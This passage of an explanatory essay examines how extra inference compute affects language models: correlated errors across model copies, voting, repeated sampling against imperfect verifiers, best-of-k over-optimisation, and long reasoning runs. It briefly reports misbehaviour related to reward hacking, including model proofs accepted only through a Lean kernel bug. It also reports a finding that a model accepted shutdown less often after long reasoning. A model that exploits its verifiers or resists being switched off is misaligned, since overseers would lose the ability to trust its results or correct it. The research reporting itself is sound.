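| 3 different models of similar accuracy (Josef Chen) | 0.42 | 1.6 |
| 9 models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 30 copies of one model (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | 0.91 | 1.1 |
| 30 answers from different models (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | 0.59 | 1.7 |

The tasks differ between studies, so the fairest comparisons are between rows from the same study. In Chen's experiment, the three copies' errors were correlated, so together they were equivalent to only about 1.15 independent models, a loss of about 1.85. Replacing the copies with different but comparable models recovered about a quarter of that loss. In a group of thirty, using different models recovered only about 2% of the loss.

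### When less correlation makes little difference

Sometimes one model checks another's work, and what matters is how often both accept the same false claim. If each model accepts a share p of false claims, both accept a share

p² + ρ × p(1 − p)

If two models each accept a fraction p of false claims and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept the same false claim with probability p² + ρp(1 − p). The p² is the overlap expected by chance. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, trained simple classifiers to read from a model's internal activity whether it treated a claim as true. With one kind of classifier, choosing two models from different families instead of the same one lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. If each model accepted 20% of false claims, shared errors would fall from 9.8% to 8.2%. The measured rate fell only to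 8.9%, and with another kind of classifier it rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. A more accurate checker would often help more than a less similar one, because accuracy affects both terms of the formula.

Correlations between pairs of models are also a poor guide to how often the entire group fails. Chen gave 67 models 330 mathematics problems, and all of them failed on 17, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. A vote among these models could have been right on at most 94.8% of the problems.

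The format of the question mattered too. For each of 79 graduate-level science questions, at least one model picked the right answer from a list of options. When Chen removed the options, every model got the same ten questions wrong. The counts are small, but the difference is relevant to judgement because a laboratory deciding what to study next doesn't start with a list that is certain to include the best choice.

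### Similar ideas

On open-ended questions, a thousand copies of a model may keep proposing the same few ideas. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to each of 25 models, 50 times per request, and used software to score how similar the answers were. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, whereas answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Different models also gave similar answers, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Most answers to a request for a metaphor about time compared it to a river.

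Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reply in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two answers to the same request will look alike because they share a subject and a format. Between 20% and 32% of answer pairs that expressed different ideas also scored above 0.8 for similarity. This explains part of the effect, but the original pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that about 80% of 750 metaphors for time from 15 newer models used a river. Neither paper compared the models with people, who might also choose rivers often.

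Models that make similar judgements can reject the same people repeatedly, even when nobody combines those judgements. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants (0.75^20) would have received no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. Some of those applicants may have been unqualified, in which case the models' agreement was correct.

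### Varied instructions and weighted votes

An operator with only one model can give its copies different instructions. Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, tested this on 50 olympiad-level mathematics problems, with eight copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b voting on each. Some copies had instructions to start with small cases, work backwards or classify the problem before solving it. The ordinary system solved 39.3 problems on average over 21 runs, with scores from 34 to 42. Three mixtures of instructions solved 40, 40 and 38 in one run each, well within that range. The alternative instructions generally did worse on their own, so any gain in independence may have come with a loss of accuracy. Switching to the smaller gpt-oss-20b had a much larger effect, lowering the average to 31.

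Changing the instructions didn't make the models measurably more independent in Kohli's experiment either. With reworded instructions, the nine models were still the equivalent of about 2.2 independent voices, and asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the figure to 1.9. Fortuna and Bertalanič saw a small improvement when each copy had its own prompt, but they tried so many remedies that it could have been chance. They also raised the temperature, which makes a model's random draws more varied, but this changed a group's error by about 1% at most.

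Instructions seem more useful for collecting ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompting reliably made answers to open-ended requests more varied. But varied answers can all share the same false assumption, so more variety doesn't necessarily make errors independent.

Another remedy is to give some votes more weight. On ten mathematics problems, Nitarach gave more weight to answers the model had written with greater confidence, and the score stayed at eight out of ten. That test is too small to rule out a useful gain, but there is reason to expect only a modest one, because a model can be confident in a mistake that all its copies share, and the weights then strengthen the wrong majority.

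Kohli weighted each model's vote by its accuracy on questions with known answers. On four datasets, the weighting closed at most 1% of the gap between the vote's actual accuracy and the accuracy independent voters would have achieved. A method that infers each model's reliability from the pattern of agreement closed 11% of the gap on one dataset, but did worse than a plain vote on two others.

### Pooled forecasts and different information

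Averaging is a natural choice for forecasts, because nobody can check them when the decision is due. Shared bias limits the gain here too. For example, if every model overestimates the probability of "yes", their average forecast will also be too high.

The Fermi experiments suggest that pooling different models brings only limited gains, at least for estimates. When Fortuna and Bertalanič mixed five models of similar accuracy, the error was 6.6% lower than when each model was pooled only with its own copies. But none of the 4,928 mixtures they tried did significantly better than the best group of copies of a single model. They also used questions with known answers to correct the models' overall tendency to guess too high or too low. This removed that bias, but not the errors on individual questions. Similarly, a forecaster could use past results to correct a general lean towards "yes" and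 still not know which of today's forecasts are wrong.

Copies could also read different things. The experiments of Kohli, Nitarach, and Fortuna and Bertalanič did not test this, because all the voters, whether copies or different models, started with the same information about each question. In principle, it could help more than new instructions. Suppose 60% of the variation in a forecaster's errors comes from the model's weights, 30% from gaps in what it has read and 10% from random draws. If all copies read the same documents, their errors correlate at 0.9, and any number of them count as at most about 1.1 independent forecasters. If each reads a separate, equally good selection, the correlation falls to 0.6 and the limit rises to about 1.7.

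However, averaging may be the wrong way to combine such forecasts. Suppose two copies both start at 50% and each move to 70% after reading different reports. Their average is also 70%. But if the reports are independent, each one multiplies the odds by 7/3, so together they give odds of 49 to 9, or about 84%. A single copy that read both reports could reach 84% without pooling, so dividing up the reading makes most sense when there is too much for one copy to read.

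## Whether the system can pick out its best answer

Voting and averaging fail when most copies make the same mistake. A system could instead search all the answers for one that is right. The copies then don't have to be right often, as long as something can recognise the right answer when it appears.

Recognising a correct answer can be much easier than producing one. Finding the two prime factors of a very long number may take years of computing, but checking them takes one multiplication. Checking a forecast is little easier than making it, because deciding whether 70% is the right probability takes about as much knowledge as arriving at that figure.

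### Repeated sampling

In repeated sampling, a model makes many independent attempts at the same problem. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Bradley Brown, Juravsky and colleagues measured how pass@k, the share of problems solved by at least one of k attempts, grows over as many as 10,000 attempts. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real problems reported in software projects, an open model from DeepSeek solved 15.9% with one attempt per problem and 56% with 250, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system of the time. Five attempts per problem with DeepSeek's model solved 29.6% for a total of $10.80, while one attempt per problem with GPT-4o solved 24% for $39.

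Pass@k often followed a regular curve. If c is the share of problems with at least one right attempt, then approximately

c = exp(a × k^b)

where a and b are negative numbers fitted to the data. Once c is close to 1, the formula implies that each tenfold increase in attempts divides the share of unsolved problems by about the same number. On competition mathematics problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct left 17.1% unsolved after 100 attempts and 1.6% after 10,000, so each tenfold increase divided the unsolved share by a little more than 3. The formula fitted some tasks poorly, including formal proofs.

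The curve is surprising at first, because the chance that every attempt at a single problem fails shrinks much faster, at an exponential rate. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explain the curve by differences in difficulty between problems. Easy problems are solved early, and further progress depends on problems that the model gets right at most once in a thousand attempts.

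Brown and colleagues also tested three ways to choose an answer when the correct one isn't known: a majority vote, a trained scoring model, and a vote weighted by the model's scores. All three levelled off at around 100 attempts. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, the share of mathematics problems with at least one correct attempt (pass@k) rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, while the most that any of the three methods improved was from 40.5% to 41.4%. Unlike a vote, a scoring model can in principle pick out a right answer that appears only five times in 10,000 attempts, but this one failed to do so.

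The right answers probably came from valid reasoning rather than lucky guesses. Brown and colleagues read the reasoning behind 105 correct answers to grade-school problems and found it sound in more than 90% of cases, including on problems the model rarely solved. A better verifier would therefore have had sound reasoning to recognise.

### The limit set by an imperfect verifier

Suppose 10% of a model's attempts at a problem are right, and a checker accepts every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, the checker accepts all 100 right answers and 45 of the 900 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right with probability 100/145, or 69%. With 10,000 attempts, it accepts 1,000 right answers and 450 wrong ones, and the probability is still 69%.

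In general, let p be the share of attempts that are right, t the share of right answers the checker accepts, and f the share of wrong answers it accepts. The probability that an accepted answer is right is

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula. More attempts only make it more likely that the checker accepts something. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact chance of submitting a right answer after k attempts, which is the formula above multiplied by 1 − (1 − s)^k, where s = pt + (1 − p)f is the chance that the checker accepts any one attempt. In the example, s is 14.5%:

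| Attempts | At least one is right | System submits a right answer | System submits a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 4.5% |
| 10 | 65% | 55% | 25% |
| 20 | 88% | 66% | 30% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 69% | 31% |

If the checker never accepted a wrong answer, the limit would be 100%. The system could then largely make up for rejecting half of the right answers by making about twice as many attempts. More attempts don't make up for accepting wrong answers, which does the most harm on hard problems, where repeated sampling is most tempting. If only 1% of attempts are right, the same checker's accepted answers are right 17% of the time.

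*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) tested this argument on two sets of short programming tasks. Each set had its original tests and a much more thorough collection that other researchers added later. The paper used the original tests as the verifier and the thorough ones to decide whether a program was correct. In one task, a program had to return the positive numbers in a list. One model's program also dropped the decimal part of each number, but it passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

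Programs from weaker models were more likely to pass the original tests and then fail the thorough ones. For many of these models, the programs that passed the original tests were correct less often than a single attempt by GPT-4o. No number of attempts could have raised those models to GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy with the original tests as the verifier.

Stroebl and colleagues then assigned a penalty to wrong programs. When the penalty was four times the value of a correct program, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they examined, even if attempts were free. When the penalty was high enough, the best number was zero.

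More attempts can make results worse because tasks differ in difficulty. In a simple model of Llama 3.1 8B by Stroebl and colleagues, 58% of tasks are easy and 42% are hard. Llama writes a correct program in 87% of attempts at an easy task and 13% at a hard one, and the tests accept a quarter of incorrect programs. An accepted program is therefore correct 96% of the time on an easy task but only 37% on a hard one. If the tests reject the first attempt, the chance that the task is hard rises from 42% to 83%. A second attempt still helps on average, but a third does not, assuming an incorrect program does as much harm as a correct one does good.

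*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports the same pattern in mathematics. When human experts rechecked answers a verifier had accepted, the share of wrong ones grew with the number of attempts the model had needed. Language models that did the same rechecking underestimated how often the verifier was wrong.

Tests can accept a larger share of a strong model's wrong programs than of a weak model's. In Iyengar's measurements on one of the two sets of programming tasks, the original tests accepted 1.5% of wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31% of wrong programs by GPT-4o, presumably because a strong model's mistakes are subtler. An operator who upgraded to a better model but had measured the tests' error rate on the old model's programs would badly underestimate it for the new one. These measurements don't contradict Stroebl and colleagues, because a strong model also makes far fewer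 mistakes. If the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, about 12% of the weak model's accepted programs are wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's.

### Picking the highest score

Many verifiers give a score instead of accepting or rejecting, and best-of-k submits the answer with the highest score. As k grows, that answer is more likely to be one the verifier has overrated, which researchers call over-optimisation. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value.

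Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a large scoring model in place of human judgement. They trained smaller scoring models to imitate it, let a small one choose the best of k answers, and had the large one rate the choice. The rating R followed the curve

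R = d(α − βd), with d = √(ln k − (k − 1)/k)

Here d measures how far selection moves the submitted answers from the model's ordinary ones. It grows slowly, from 1.2 at 10 attempts to 1.9 at 100 and 3.2 at 60,000. The numbers α and β depend on the scorer. As d increases, R rises until d = α/(2β) and then falls.

For example, with α = 1 and β = 0.25, R is 0.83 at 10 attempts, peaks at 1.00 at around 150, then falls to 0.95 at 1,000 and 0.66 at 60,000. The small scorer's ratings would rise the whole time, so an operator who watched only those ratings would miss the decline.

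Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data on up to 1,000 attempts, and it then correctly predicted the results of a run with 60,000. Larger scoring models, and those trained on more comparisons, chose better answers. Because the large model stood in for people, the experiment can't show where the peak would be with human judgement.

Ordinary noise in the scores can't explain the fall, because it reduces the gain from extra attempts but doesn't reverse it. If answers' true quality and the scorer's errors both follow bell curves with the same spread, the best-scoring answer of 100 is on average about 1.8 standard deviations better than a typical answer, and the best-scoring of 10,000 is about 2.7 better. With a perfect scorer, those figures would be 2.5 and 3.9.

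More attempts can lower quality if the scorer makes rare, large mistakes. If one answer in a thousand is terrible but gets the highest possible score, the system submits such an answer about 1% of the time with 10 attempts, 63% of the time with 1,000, and almost always with 10,000.

Newer work has found the same rise and fall elsewhere, and some partial remedies. Khalaf and colleagues proved that, under fairly general conditions, true quality either moves in one direction as k grows or changes direction once. An operator who knows the true quality of some answers can therefore find the best k. Khalaf and colleagues also tested a softer rule that favours high scores without always taking the highest. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested a similar rule on models that control robots and found that it helped only modestly.

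*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a penalty from the score of any answer unfamiliar to the scorer. On grade-school mathematics, accuracy under ordinary best-of-k rose and then fell as the number of attempts grew, but with the penalty it kept rising. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proposes, in effect, choosing at random among the answers above a cut-off score, and proves that this method does not get worse with more attempts. Both methods stop the decline, but neither can add information that the scorer lacks.

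### Proof checkers

A formal proof checker such as Lean comes closest to a perfect verifier. Its core program, the kernel, checks every step of a proof against fixed rules. For a system that searches for proofs, f is practically zero, so the system can make a million attempts as safely as one.

The kernel checks only the formal statement it receives, and a person or a model has to translate the original question into that statement. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) examined about 10,000 such statements in five collections of problems and their variants. Automatic tools raised 4,833 warnings and, in 398 cases, proved a fault such as a false statement or contradictory assumptions. The counts include copies of the same problem, so they don't give an error rate.

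Some of these faults make a problem trivial. One statement assumed that a sequence did not repeat with any period shorter than N, but did not exclude a period of zero, which every sequence has under Lean's definition. The assumption was therefore impossible, and anything can be proved from an impossible assumption. Other faults come from Lean's arithmetic, in which 2 − 3 equals 0 for natural numbers and dividing by zero gives zero.

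Models don't reliably catch such errors. In *AI4SLT* (2026), a project to formalise part of statistics, the AI agent reviewed three wrong statements several times without noticing the errors. It kept trying new ways to prove them until a person found counterexamples.

The kernel has had bugs too. In July 2026, the Lean project (2026) fixed one that a researcher had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and six days later it fixed another that could make the kernel accept any theorem. A September release fixed three more, found in adversarial testing with AI. The project reports that one bogus proof also passed a separately written checker. Exploiting the bugs took specially crafted input, so they hardly threaten proofs written in good faith, but they matter more when a developer trains a model by rewarding every proof that Lean accepts. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found at least three "proofs"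 by a DeepSeek model that had passed only because of an earlier bug in Lean.

### Test suites

Tests run a program on a limited number of inputs, so they can miss errors that occur only on other inputs. They can also reject correct programs. When Brown and colleagues ran the tests for 122 programming-contest problems on solutions known to be correct, at least one solution failed for 35 of the problems. In SWE-bench Lite, the tests for 11.3% of problems gave inconsistent results when run repeatedly on the same program.

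Error rates also vary a good deal between test suites. The contest tests that Iyengar examined rarely accepted wrong programs, unlike the tests that passed 31% of GPT-4o's wrong ones. An operator can raise the limit on accuracy by writing more tests, which lowers the error rate, but not by making more attempts. If the checker in the earlier example accepted 2.5% of wrong answers instead of 5%, the share of accepted answers that were right would rise from 69% to 82%.

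### Scoring models and models as judges

Without tests or formal proofs, developers usually train a scoring model or ask a language model to judge each answer. Iyengar analysed the verdicts of eight language models on answers to competition mathematics problems. On average, a judge accepted 93% of the right answers and 51% of the wrong ones. If 10% of attempts were right, only 17% of accepted answers would be right. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so asking more judges would not have caught most of those errors.

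Trained scoring models can pick the right answer much more reliably than a majority vote on problems that suit them. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) trained a scoring model for puzzles in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. When the 32 attempts at a puzzle included both right and wrong answers, the majority vote picked a wrong one 24.7% of the time and the scoring model did so 3.1% of the time. But answers to these puzzles are easy to check with arithmetic, so the result is little evidence of how scoring models would do on harder judgements.

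*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) describes Weaver, a method that combines more than 30 weak scorers and judges into one score. When Iyengar used Weaver's score to choose among up to 64 attempts, the chosen answer was right for 86% to 93% of the mathematics problems, compared with about 81% when language models judged the answers. On graduate-level science questions, Weaver was right about 43% of the time, less often than a single judge, which was right 46% to 49% of the time. The best verifier in one subject can be a poor choice in another, and an operator can find out only by testing it on questions with known answers.

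A weak verifier can do harm when the system has only one answer. Iyengar also studied an agent that fixed 32.5% of software problems in one attempt. When a scoring model had to approve each fix before the agent could submit it, the figure fell to 25.1%, because the scorer rejected some good fixes and the agent had no second attempt. With several attempts per problem, the same scorer was useful.

Models can gain from checking their own answers. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) had Gemini v1.5 Pro generate many answers at random and check each one. Accuracy kept improving as the number of answers and checks increased, and the model outperformed OpenAI's o1-preview on reasoning problems. Self-checking works only to the extent that a model can detect its own mistakes, which is more likely for a slip in algebra than for a false belief about the world.

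### More attempts or more checking

An operator with a fixed compute budget has to divide it between producing answers and checking them. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (2025) found that, for verifiers that write out their reasoning, the number of answers should grow 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the number of checks per answer as the budget grows. By the exponents Iyengar quotes from the paper, an operator with 100 times the compute should produce about 14 times as many answers and check each one about 6 times as often.

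Iyengar found that no fixed rule for choosing between more attempts and more checks works everywhere. More checks help only if they raise the share of right answers that pass by a larger factor than the share of wrong answers that pass. On the mathematics problems, going from one judge's verdict to a majority of nine raised acceptance of right answers by 2.6% and of wrong answers by 5.2%, so the extra verdicts were practically useless and more attempts were the better use of compute. On the science questions, nine verdicts raised acceptance of right answers by 7% and cut acceptance of wrong ones by 25%. A better verifier helps more when there are more attempts to choose from, and on these questions the extra verdicts raised final accuracy by 1.2 points with 4 attempts and by 4.8 points with 64.

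Longer checks may also be a better use of compute than more checks. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), models checked solutions to very hard mathematics problems step by step. When gpt-oss-120b could reason for longer about each solution, its score rose from 61 to 75 out of 100 on a measure that combines accepting good steps and catching bad ones. Running several short checks in parallel brought no substantial gain. *Hard2Verify* attributes this to the way each step of a proof depends on the ones before, so a model that rushes its checks misses the same things every time.

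Asking the checker a narrower question also helps. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) tested two ways of finding flawed solutions to problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. The first asked a model 16 times whether the whole solution was valid. The second had the model name possible errors, then asked it about each one 16 times. Both aimed to reject no more than 5% of valid solutions. The first method caught none of the 58 flawed solutions, because the model had also rejected a few valid ones all 16 times, so even a unanimous vote was not a safe basis for rejection. The second caught 45 of the 58 and wrongly rejected 2 of 50 valid solutions. It used more compute per solution, but more votes on whole solutions would probably not have achieved the same result.

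Good checking can take a lot of compute. Weaver kept improving up to about 512 × 10^18 operations per question, whereas a majority vote stopped improving at 4 to 8 × 10^18. A small model trained to imitate Weaver's scores kept most of the gain with 97% less compute. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) also favours scoring models that use little compute when the budget is limited, because compute spent on checking could otherwise be used for more attempts.

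### Diagnosis and strategy

A hospital could have a hundred copies of a model each propose a diagnosis and have a scoring model pick one. No proof checker can verify a diagnosis, but the hospital has past cases in which the true diagnosis later became clear. It could use them to estimate how often the scorer approves right and wrong diagnoses, and to find the number of attempts at which accuracy peaks. The estimates would hold only for similar patients and the same model, and past records can contain wrong diagnoses that nobody discovered.

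Suppose the hospital found that approved diagnoses were right 69% of the time. If a wrong treatment does more than about 2.2 times (0.69/0.31) as much harm as the right one does good, acting on the approved diagnosis is worse on average than waiting to treat. Running a thousand copies instead of a hundred would not change that, but a blood test might, because it adds evidence from outside the model. Extra inference compute may therefore be more useful for choosing the test that would best distinguish the likely diagnoses than for proposing more diagnoses.

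A company choosing a strategy has few comparable past decisions and may never learn how the rejected plans would have turned out, so it can't measure the scorer's error rates or find the number of candidates beyond which results get worse. If the scorer favors plans that sound convincing, the top plan out of 10,000 may mostly be the most convincing-sounding one. Choosing among ten would reduce this risk.

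Parts of a strategy can be checked even when the whole cannot. A plan may depend on a supplier doubling its deliveries by March, or on a competitor's patent expiring next year. A system could list such assumptions and check each one for errors, as in the search for specific errors in the Putnam solutions. This would rule out plans based on false assumptions, but the company would still have to choose among the rest.

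## Whether longer thinking keeps helping

A company that can't tell which of 10,000 plans is best could instead have one copy work on a single plan for much longer. OpenAI's charts for o1 suggested that longer reasoning improves answers, but they covered short competition problems. Researchers have since let models work on one task for millions of tokens, and have also found tasks on which longer reasoning leads to worse answers.

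### Budgets of 5 to 100 million tokens

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study for the UK institute AISI, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models far more tokens per task than testers usually allow. They tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4, which came out between May 2025 and March 2026.

All six models attempted five benchmarks. FrontierMath contains expert-level mathematics problems, and Humanity's Last Exam contains specialist questions from many fields. In HealthBench, a grading model marks medical answers against physicians' criteria. SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench 2.0 test software engineering and command-line work. McFadyen and colleagues also reanalysed AISI's earlier results on two hacking tests. Ten models had attempted 71 short exercises, and five had attempted The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step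 attack on a company network. Token budgets ranged from 5 million per run on Humanity's Last Exam to 100 million on The Last Ones.

Such long runs exceed the amount of text a model can process at once, so the software replaced older parts of the record with a summary whenever the text passed 130,000 tokens. On the five main benchmarks, a model could submit up to 999 answers per run. In one condition, it received feedback after each submission on whether the answer was right (or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned), and a right answer ended the run. In the other, it received only confirmation that the software had saved the answer. A run also ended early if the model submitted essentially the same answer three or more times in a row. Each model made five runs per task in each condition. The hacking tests always gave feedback.

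The gains beyond the usual budgets varied enormously:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
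| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The last column divides each gain by the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets. This makes the Terminal-Bench gain larger, since it looks small mainly because the budget rose by only 37%. All six models were still improving on Terminal-Bench at 10 million tokens, as were all ten models on the short hacking exercises. The FrontierMath figure is less reliable than it looks, because the test had only 12 problems and 11.7 points is about 1.4 of them.

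The models hardly ever used the full 10 million tokens available to them on HealthBench, so the flat result doesn't show that this much medical reasoning is useless. Every run without feedback ended because the model was repeating its answer, which suggests that a larger budget helps only if the model finds something new to do with it.

Feedback on whether each answer was right made the most difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where being able to resubmit raised the share of runs with a correct answer by 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 points without it. On SWE-Bench Pro the gains were 16.0 and 12.7 points, and on the other three benchmarks feedback had no statistically significant effect on eventual success. This feedback acts as a perfect verifier, so the 25.2-point gain has little relevance to forecasts or strategies. The 9.3-point gain is closer to what a model can do alone, though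 a run still counts as successful if any of its answers was right.

Newer models made better use of large budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving at smaller budgets than most of the later ones. AISI saw a similar change in hacking tests, where earlier models soon lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes, while models released since November 2025 could use budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. McFadyen and colleagues attribute most of the progress between generations to solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably, and less to using fewer tokens. As with the curves Tillman discussed, outsiders can't tell whether these gains went beyond the compute used in training.

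### One long attempt or ten short ones

McFadyen and colleagues then used the same runs to compare two ways of using a fixed number of tokens. On FrontierMath, for example, they compared one attempt of 10 million tokens with ten separate attempts of 1 million each, and counted a problem as solved if any of the ten solved it.

| Benchmark | One long attempt | Ten short attempts | Total budget at which ten attempts pull ahead |
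|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5 to 10 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9 to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23 to 30 million |

Splitting the budget helped most on the two benchmarks that require only an answer. The other three require a model to run programs and build on the results, so an attempt with a tenth of the budget may end before it reaches the useful part of the work. On those three, ten attempts did better than a single long one only near the largest budget tested.

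The advantage of ten attempts over one long attempt was smaller for newer models on all five benchmarks. The three newest models did better with one long attempt on FrontierMath, as did Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench. This evidence is suggestive at best, because it comes from six models and only 12 FrontierMath problems. Newer models also solve more tasks in one attempt, which leaves fewer for the other nine to solve, but that can't explain why ten attempts sometimes did worse than one long attempt.

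The scores for ten attempts are pass@10, so an operator could match them only by recognising the right attempt. For SWE-Bench Pro, a good test suite might identify it. For Humanity's Last Exam, an operator without an answer key would have to take a vote among the attempts or use a scoring model, and could lose much of the 19-point advantage.

Another problem with the HealthBench figure is that some of the 28-point gain is probably noise. A run counted as a success if its answer scored above the median, and the marks were unreliable. When stronger models re-marked a sample of answers, the original mark was more than 0.2 too high for 17% and more than 0.2 too low for 18%, on a scale where 1 is a perfect answer. McFadyen and colleagues argue that such errors cancel out, which is true of an average but not of pass@10. Pass@10 needs only one success in ten, so a mark that is too high can create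 a success, while a mark that is too low often changes nothing. The marking of Humanity's Last Exam was much more reliable, with one wrong answer accepted among 2,186.

### Scores that cannot fall

In the main results, a run counts as solved once the model first submits a right answer. If the model finds the answer after 1 million tokens and replaces it with a wrong one after 3 million, the run still counts as solved at 10 million. The curves therefore can't fall, so they can't show any harm from longer work.

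To see how much this mattered, McFadyen and colleagues rescored the runs that had no feedback, counting only the first or last answer, which is closer to how people use a model. Success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. They did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, where models kept a correct program once they had one. The comparison between long and short attempts came out the same way under every scoring rule. A small pilot suggested that on some benchmarks a language model could recover much of the loss by choosing among the answers in a run.

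The study also limited each model call to 16,000 tokens of reasoning. Its long runs consisted of many such calls, with tool results or new submissions in between, so they provide little evidence about the effects of reasoning too long without interruption.

### Tasks on which longer reasoning does worse

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks where accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer, a pattern called inverse scaling. They tested nine models: Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, OpenAI's o3-mini, o4-mini and o3, and the open models Qwen3-32B, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1.

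The simplest task was to count two things. A question might mention an apple and an orange, include as many as five irrelevant statements about probabilities or pieces of computer code, and then ask how many fruits there are. With little or no reasoning, Opus 4 was right nearly every time. With long reasoning, it kept trying to use the irrelevant information, and its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% when the distractions were mathematical and to about 80% when they were code.

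OpenAI's models were mostly unaffected by these distractions but had trouble with questions that resembled a famous puzzle. One such question gave the odds that two people in a room share a birthday and asked how many rooms there were. The answer was one, but models recognised the birthday paradox and started calculating. o3's accuracy rose when Gema and colleagues added more distractions, apparently because the puzzle became harder to recognise.

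Another task, predicting students' grades from their habits, is closer to judgement. Study time was the best predictor, correlating at 0.73 with actual grades. When Opus 4 answered without long reasoning, it relied mostly on study time. As it reasoned for longer, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, which seemed relevant but predicted little, and its errors grew. Several other models also got worse, though the results were mixed and Qwen3-32B improved. Showing the models 8 or 16 students with their actual grades stopped the decline for every model except o3-mini. Longer reasoning could not supply the evidence these examples gave about which habits mattered.

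Gema and colleagues also asked models how they would feel about being switched off. Claude Sonnet 4 gave an accepting answer 60% of the time with little reasoning and 47% of the time with a lot. For o3, the share rose slightly, from 72% to 76%. Most of the other safety questions showed no clear trend.

The last task was a set of logic puzzles in which each clue rules out some arrangements, and the results depended on how Gema and colleagues varied the length of reasoning. In one method, they gave the model a token budget and told it to use all of it. In the other, they let the model choose the length, collected five answers to each question and compared the shorter ones with the longer ones. When the models chose the length, all nine did worse in their longer answers. When the researchers set the budget, four of the nine did better overall with more reasoning, and most of the others showed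 no clear trend.

A model may write more because it has already gone wrong. The longest answers to the puzzles were full of second-guessing and abandoned hypotheses, which fits that explanation. The tests with a set budget are therefore better evidence that extra reasoning causes mistakes. In those tests, extra reasoning clearly hurt Claude models on the counting questions and did much less harm elsewhere.

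Letting models stop early reduced the harm but didn't remove it. When Gema and colleagues told models that they needn't use the whole budget, the Claude 4 models' grade predictions worsened less, and Opus 4 lost less accuracy on questions with code. Claude models still became less accurate on the counting questions with mathematical distractions. On the logic puzzles, o3 stopped getting worse, but o3-mini and o4-mini, which had improved when told to use the full budget, got worse.

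*Lost in the Noise* (2026) found the same effect in another set of reasoning models. Without distractions, longer answers were less accurate on two benchmarks and more accurate on two others. But when the prompt contained misleading material, longer answers were less accurate on every benchmark and for every model. This comparison also sorted answers by length, so part of the pattern could again be due to models going wrong early.

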